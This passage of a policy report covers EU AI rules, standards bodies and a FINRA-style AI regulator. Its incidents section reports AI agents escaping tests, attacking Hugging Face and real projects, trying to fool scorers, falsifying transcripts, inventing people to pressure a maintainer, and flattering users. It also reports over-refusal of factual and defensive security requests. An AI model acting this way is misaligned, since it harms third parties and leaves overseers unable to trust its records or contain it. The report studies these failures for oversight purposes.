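| Protecting the model's weights | 11 of 12 | A minimum attacker to plan for: about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million |
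| Outside evaluation | Some mentioned it, with different triggers | A general duty, with exceptions |
| Incident reporting | Some, including Anthropic and Microsoft, had procedures | Fixed deadlines for telling the authorities |
| Reports on each model | Companies decided what to disclose | A full report to the AI Office |

The code mostly keeps the structure of the companies' frameworks but removes some of the companies' discretion. It adds harmful manipulation to the risks that most frameworks had in common. The code now also influences company frameworks. METR (2025) has published an outline for them that marks which parts derive from the code or the Act.

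The code has a stricter rule on when to stop than Anthropic's current policy, at least on paper. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with no exception for a company whose competitors are careless. Anthropic signed the code and seven months later dropped its own unconditional promise to pause. Its policy can still be compatible with the code because each signatory defines "acceptable" for itself. A company that loosens its definition can continue without breaking the rule, although it has to justify the change to the AI Office.

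IEEE 2846 and UL 4600 left the same decision to the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly criticise the code for requiring only that safeguards be "appropriate" or "state of the art" in a company's own reasoned judgement. They expect this to produce conflicting interpretations and make enforcement harder.

The report on each model is a clearer advance. It must contain all the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The examples give the AI Office a chance to detect a bad test that the company describes well, and the Office can ask for more. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

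The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. It normally gets the report by the time a model goes on sale, but a company acting in good faith can submit a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. A model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before the regulator sees all the evidence.

### Outside evaluators and incident deadlines

Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" relative to a suitable reference model, or the company searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. A company that uses either exception must explain why in its report to the AI Office.

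The first exception has a weakness because a model released before the code can serve as a reference if it meets further conditions, even though nobody assessed it under the code. This weakness will matter less as new models become more capable than any available in mid-2025. The second exception could matter for longer, because qualified evaluators are scarce and the company judges who is qualified.

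After release, the company must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to its most capable public version of the model, the model's written reasoning where it exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Evaluators' work under the code should be easier than Goldberg and Wagner's work on Netscape's browser, although the company still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

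The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm that the model directly or indirectly caused:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

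The company must then update the authorities at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadline for the first report is counted from the day the company learns of the incident. If it learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a cyberattack on 1 February, the first report is due by 6 March. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore learn of an incident late, or never, without missing a deadline. To limit this, the code requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers.

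The third row fills a gap in most company frameworks, which cover only catastrophes. Under the code, a company must report even a single death if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the death. The Commission has published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

### Who signed

Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

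Meta must still comply with the law despite refusing to sign the code. It has to satisfy the AI Office without the code's ready-made method, which may take more work and lead to more disputes. This is probably why so many companies signed. The code's safety duties cost money, but following the code is a fairly predictable way to meet obligations that companies would have anyway. Responsible Care's members didn't have this reason to take its codes seriously.

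CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested soon after the code was published that its safety chapter might indicate what companies will have to do worldwide. xAI has adopted the code's risk categories in its own framework, which gives this some support, though so far it has adopted only the vocabulary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Until then, it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to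 enforce, had already tested Mythos.

On 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set, sent to companies that the Commission didn't name, covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and if its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

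The Commission then turned to incidents from the summer in which AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked real organisations. It convened its panel of scientific experts on 9 October and sent both companies requests for information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the companies replied on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

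The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official disagrees, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That seems sensible for an escape, but it means the law applies only after the precautions have failed. The code is broader because its signatories also promise to manage risks during development.

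A fine can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The AI Office has less impressive resources for building a case. It had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, several of which do other work. The chairs wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues compare annual pay for senior technical staff:

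| Employer | Approximate pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, and sometimes over $724,000 |

The AI Office pays less than half of what METR does at both the bottom and the top of the salary range, whereas INPO matched industry salaries. The office's power to demand access to a model is of limited use without enough people who know how to test it.

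There is no public evidence so far that the code has revealed a failure. The public learned of the summer's attacks from announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and one of the victims. Only afterwards did the Commission send its questions, which included how many incidents there had been and whether any had affected European organisations. The code requires a first incident report to identify the victims and the chain of events, so proper reports would have answered some of this months earlier. The companies may have thought that the duty to report didn't cover tests, or the Commission may have wanted legally binding answers. Incident reports are also confidential, so the AI Office could know of failures that the public doesn't. Even so, reporting failures only to the regulator helps other developers and users less than making them public.

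### The slower route of formal standards

The code took nine months, while EN 18286 took about four times as long. JTC 21's delay in producing standards for high-risk AI was a major reason the EU postponed the corresponding legal duties to December 2027 and August 2028. If the standards fail altogether, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications".

Speed alone isn't a fair test, because the chairs could settle a disagreement by choosing the wording, whereas JTC 21 had to persuade national bodies and then win their votes. The standards also have stronger legal effect than the code once the Commission accepts them. But the committee's delay left companies without rules and gave them a reason to ask for more time.

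ISO/IEC 42001 is already available. Like EN 18286, it is a management standard, and managing risk is only one part of what it covers. A certificate shows that an auditor found the required processes in place, but people sometimes mistake it for proof that a company's AI is safe. The certificate doesn't establish whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon, and it doesn't depend on which model the company releases next. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, cite Anthropic as one of the standard's early users. Anthropic's models still broke into three organisations during tests.

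Some of the standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed preferred to certify the organisation, because language models change so often that a certificate for a particular version could be out of date within months. That is reasonable if customers understand what the certificate covers, but someone still has to test the model.

### Gaps in frameworks and in standards

Ziosi and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk-management standards such as ISO 31000. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair for the code's safety chapter, so the comparison reflects the views of someone who helped combine company frameworks with such standards.

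The frameworks name the abilities that worry a company but rarely explain why a threshold lies where it does, how likely harm is once a model crosses it, or whether "High" for cyberattacks means as much danger as "High" for biological weapons. No company offers a figure for a frontier model comparable to the limit in aviation, where catastrophic failures must be rarer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

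Risk-management standards require a company to define risk, justify its criteria, record its decisions and provide enough staff and money, but they don't specify which risks an AI developer should look for. General standards such as ISO 31000 don't explicitly cover incident reporting, and they rarely mention third-party testing or early warning signs that should trigger deeper tests.

The code fills many of these gaps. It uses named dangers and capability tiers, as the frameworks do, and requires reasons, resources and estimates of probability and severity, as the standards do. But a company may give those estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so it can satisfy the code without giving a number. There may be no honest alternative at present, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of flights and failures behind aviation's figure.

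### Should standards bodies stay away from the frontier?

Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional bodies such as ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" matters, which experts already understand well, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations. For example, ISO would set out the general process for evaluating a model, and an industry consortium or a government AI institute would supply the tests. They base this on 50 interviews with people who write, use or compete with formal standards, and on a case study of bias in language models.

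The interviews support the argument on speed and participation. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. One interviewee thought a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable taking part, by which time a fast project would be finished. Another said that company-funded experts work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Large companies can also place staff on several national committees, each with its own vote. Some frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent, as the economic models would predict.

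The EU's experience also supports the division. Its standards committee has finished a standard on quality management, a subject with a long history, while the code, which took nine months to write, covers loss of control and cyberattacks.

However, the case study casts doubt on the idea that age makes a subject suitable for ISO. Researchers have studied algorithmic bias for decades, but people still disagree about what is fair. One interviewee said that a test used in US employment law, which compares how often different groups are selected, would be illegal to apply in Britain. The same problem arose with the values that IEEE 2846 left to governments. A subject is ready for a technical committee when people agree on both the goal and the method, which may never happen for some old questions.

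A bigger weakness of Roberts and Ziosi's proposal is that ISO would rely on industry consortia, as well as government institutes, for technical details. In frontier AI, those details include which tests a model must pass and how much help it may give a would-be attacker, and they determine whether a safety rule restricts anyone. If a consortium of developers decides them, ISO could end up endorsing whatever those developers already do, as the US government did when it copied the American Petroleum Institute's standards into law. Government institutes are safer partners, but Roberts and Ziosi found that standards bodies had only weak links with them.

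The code deals with new risks in another way. Independent experts write the rules quickly, and a public authority enforces them. This avoids both ISO's slowness and a consortium's conflict of interest. But the code has no settled process for revision, and the experts who wrote it left when they finished. Unless the Commission regularly convenes such a group, the code will become outdated, as other standards do.

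## AI failures of 2025 and 2026: who found them

Company safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice are of little use if nobody notices when a model misbehaves. Users or victims were the first to notice some of the failures of 2025 and 2026, and the developers' own staff were the first to notice others. Outsiders caught problems that companies had missed, but several of the worst failures happened in tests that outsiders had built or were running, so these cases don't support a simple preference for outside checking.

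### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other's tests would measure the models themselves.

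OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its factual accuracy tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more false statements. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate when a simulated user wanted help with something like a terrorist attack. It also reported that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, and that every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, flattering users or going along with their mistaken beliefs.

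A company has little reason to invent a result that favours a competitor, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is credible. The comparisons were rough because the scenarios were artificial and each company knew better how to get good results from its own models. People were already using all six models, so the exercise came too late to stop a release. It resembled INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, but no insurer or regulator backed it, and neither company had to fix anything.

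### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that within days they were posting examples of it praising obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In early May OpenAI explained that the update had passed its automated tests and that people in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the trial was a poor check because people tend to like flattery. The testers' impressions were the only evidence against the update, and OpenAI released it.

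OpenAI's testers had the first hint of the model's flattery, and its users then made the problem obvious. OpenAI added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over a behaviour problem even if the only evidence was someone's impression. Users caught this failure quickly because it appeared in their own conversations, but they can't catch failures this way in a model the company hasn't released.

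### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring caught the intrusion, but the company didn't know which model was responsible.

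OpenAI was running the agents to test how well several models could exploit software flaws. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them pass the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
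|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident and starts repairs, without knowing about the message board |
| 8 July | With testing under way again, agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
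| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

People at OpenAI were therefore the first to see a warning sign, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. The security team fixed the damage and let the tests resume. But they didn't expose the failure mode, because the leaders who handled the July outage never learned what the team had seen.

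OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but those are the monitors it had in late August, after a month of studying this attack.

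OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and tests in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. It has also written clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. After the most severe kind of alert, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

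Hugging Face also found a problem that a developer would be unlikely to find in its own tests. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim examining attack code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. It didn't conclude that the safeguards were a mistake, and it sent feedback to the companies concerned.

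### Six days at OpenAI

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated what the agents had done. OpenAI didn't pay the researchers. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

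Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts, the records of what they had done, for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. They also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts studied. The falsifications they found were obvious, small-scale experiments, but this may be the most worrying finding in the report, because anyone who investigates an AI incident relies on such records.

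OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit the investigators received nearly 1,200, with some overlap, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They revised their report substantially after each return visit, so a two-day investigation would have produced a much weaker account.

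OpenAI still controlled a good deal of the investigation:

- It limited the period to 26 June–13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and much of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- The agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.
- It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how it had trained the main model.
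- The investigators couldn't put questions to that model.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They admit they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model.

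Their report provides strong evidence of what the agents did, but almost none of why nobody at OpenAI acted on the warning in May. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of that. METR has since called for outsiders to lead or review deep investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers faking results, escaping from tests or otherwise acting against their users' intentions.

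### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In one, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the site hosting it removed it.

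Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so the victims couldn't have reported the incidents. No outside researcher had the transcripts either, which makes this the best example of a failure that was found because a company examined its own work. Anthropic told the victims within days of finding the incidents. By contrast, the government didn't receive notice of the June access to a Medicare portal until September.

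But Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incident as serious as the first four.

Anthropic's first explanation was also too generous. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access and they kept saying the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its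 models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It concedes it shouldn't have made strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

Symantec's 2015 review of its own certificates also missed most of the problem, but Google could check Symantec's count against public logs. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its July count that way. To its credit, Anthropic corrected both the count and the explanation itself, but it found the fourth incident only because it had agreed to show its records to someone else.

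It has since signed an agreement that gives METR broader access than Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. METR gets at least eight weeks, can look at transcripts from outside the incident period, and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

### One testing firm, several developers

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a firm that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither had noticed it was on. About a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also reached the internet because of a configuration error at Irregular, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian report that draws on Reuters. Meta's and Google's cases involved Irregular too.

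Some invented numbers show how sharing an evaluator changes the risk. Suppose that any evaluator has a 5% chance of leaving internet access open by mistake:

| | Four developers with separate evaluators | Four developers sharing one evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer is affected | About 18.5% | 5% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Average number of developers affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |

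Sharing an evaluator makes failures affect several developers at once, without raising the average number affected. One discovery can also protect all of them, as long as the evaluator passes it on. An evaluator with several large clients is well placed to notice a pattern that no single developer could see. In this case, though, a client made the discovery by searching its old transcripts.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed tests, "third-party evaluations above all". The company had assumed a simulated target was low-risk. It had also relied on outsiders to contain its models, although outside evaluators usually check the developer.

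### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with no model to sell, so it is more independent of the developers than a testing firm they pay. It had its own incident less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

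In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that another user of GitHub, the site that hosts the project, had flagged the code as malicious. This apparently happened before AISI knew of the problem, since the agent was still running and replied to the accusation.

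AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI published its account on 4 August. It found no real-world harm from the actions, but says that in several cases harm was avoided only because people outside the institute were alert.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, as it normally did in cyber tests, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped. AISI admits that it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for the test. AISI's list of posts shows that on 21 July it had published a post reporting "cheating behaviour in all of our cyber capability evaluations", which gave it some reason to be more careful. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but both involve a model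 ignoring the limits of its task.

On 23 October AISI (2026) published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Its researchers recreated the exercise in a simulation, gave the model a summary of its actions so far, and either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would do harm. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

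*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the post, found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also gave bad reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The report found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. It advises evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real, which is the opposite of what Anthropic had done in July.

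Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed one transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

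AISI and Anthropic both describe Mythos 5 as unusually ready to attack. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either analysis alone, because AISI had a reason to blame the model and Anthropic had a reason to blame the test. Both ran their experiments in simulations, where a model that says its targets aren't real is correct, so it is hard to know how often Mythos 5 would behave this way towards real people.

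### Similar rules after similar failures

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all announced similar rules for dangerous tests within about two months of the attack on Hugging Face. All three want tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring that can stop a run or alert someone who can. Anthropic and AISI also want to check beforehand that a task is solvable, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for a way around the rules. OpenAI has put more emphasis on training its models to stop when they meet an impossible one.

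A government body and two competing companies reached these rules separately, without a committee, after reading one another's reports. One would expect companies to agree quickly on safety rules like these, because the rules are easier to follow than a promise to pause development, and accidentally breaking into a stranger's systems is embarrassing and possibly illegal.

Anthropic has gone further by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its practices. These include live monitoring, solvable tasks, no internet access by default, and a prompt that clearly states what the model may not touch. Because Anthropic controls access to something the evaluators need, its rule can spread without a vote, as a browser maker's can. Letting a developer set conditions for the people who check its models carries some danger, but these conditions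 are fairly harmless because they concern how to contain a model, not what an evaluator may conclude or publish.

### A way for outsiders to report flaws

Neither Hugging Face nor the GitHub user who flagged Mythos 5's code could tell whose agent they were dealing with, so they couldn't report it to the developer. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues had argued that AI lacks the reporting system that software security has built up over decades. They made three proposals:

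- Researchers should report flaws in a standard form, so that a developer can reproduce and rank them.
- Companies should run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers who act in good faith from legal action or the loss of their accounts.
- A shared system should pass each report to every developer it may concern, because a flaw in one company's model often affects others.

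The third proposal fits the events of July 2026 best. Hugging Face's public post served the purpose of such a system by chance, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. OpenAI's own post then prompted Anthropic to search its records. If Hugging Face had kept quiet or told only the police, both discoveries might have taken longer.

Outside reports would have helped less with the failures themselves. Longpre and colleagues focused mainly on systems that people can already use, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o. Most of the 2026 failures happened in private tests, where an outsider can see only the damage, and two of Anthropic's victims didn't notice any. An outside report could prompt a developer to search, but the developer would still have to keep good records and be willing to look.

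### Finders and delays

The delay in this table runs from the first known event to the first public account, unless the table says otherwise.

| Failure | Who noticed first | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Some of OpenAI's expert testers, then users | A few days after release | OpenAI tests for flattery and can block a release over behaviour |
| Early signs of OpenAI's agents breaking their limits | An OpenAI team | About eight weeks | OpenAI has clearer rules on passing on warnings |
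| The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Five days, plus five more until OpenAI took responsibility | OpenAI monitors tests as well as products |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic set conditions for outside evaluators |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About eight months | Anthropic searched far more of its records |
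| AISI's incident | Apparently a GitHub user, then AISI's security team | Ten days | AISI must justify internet access and is adding live monitoring |

The table can't give a detection rate for companies or outsiders, although outsiders appear to have been faster and companies to have found more. A rate requires the total number of failures, including those nobody has found or disclosed. The finders also had different opportunities, since users, for example, can't inspect private tests. The discoveries weren't independent either, because one disclosure led to the next. Anthropic found three of its four known incidents in its first search, but this 75% isn't a detection rate, because the later search also relied on Claude to judge the transcripts and could have missed the same kinds of incident.

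## The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan, and its alternatives

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The three companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA answers to a government agency, but the body they reportedly plan would not.

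### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls this type of body a supervised self-regulatory organisation. Firms have to join, the industry pays, and a government agency can direct the organisation or veto its decisions. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A rule works as follows:

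1. FINRA writes the rule.
2. The SEC decides whether to approve it. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, though it rarely edits them.
3. After approval, the rule binds every member with the force of law.
4. FINRA inspects its members and punishes those that break the rule.
5. A member can appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court.

Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

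FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 from the industry. If the board decides by simple majority, the public governors can outvote the industry only when all 12 agree. If one sides with the industry, the vote is tied, and if two do, the industry has a majority. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, mentions a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own changing conflicts of interest pull the board away from the public's priorities. On a board split like FINRA's, drift in a single public governor could be enough to remove the public majority.

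FINRA's critics say it is too lenient with the firms that pay for it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives several examples. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it applied the label to none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding FINRA lax, but it used public records that anyone can check.

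Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Suppose, hypothetically, that compliance costs a firm $10 million a year and that FINRA catches a firm that skimps once every five years on average. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to make skimping unprofitable, and a $5 million fine would be a minor business expense. FINRA has this problem even though it has legal powers that most industry associations lack.

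### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any developer whose model passed the benchmark thresholds would count as a frontier lab. The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, keep strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund enough safety research.

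The labs would also share their models with the body, voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the tests would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. According to a passage that SiliconANGLE quotes, models would have to pass the assessment "to be deployed in the US market" once it had proved "effective and robust". This requirement would apply to foreign models and to open ones, which anyone can download.

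Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body's standards would be multi-stakeholder as long as the independent members were really independent. He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

The proposal won unusually wide support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, saw merit in it. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead work on the EU's code, understood the practical reasons for making the plan voluntary at first but said it needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing, according to Kahn's column.

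 He also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

The review period of "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab that handed over its model three days before release would still comply. Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule. A review before release would also have missed most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

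### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

Thomas suggested an AI version of FINRA in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. The US government was improvising at the time. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its new Fable 5 model, and Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks without any established procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

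Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The White House was reviewing the plan. At that point, the companies and at least part of the administration wanted roughly the same kind of body.

The federal part then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of the same events, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

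On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with a standards body without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

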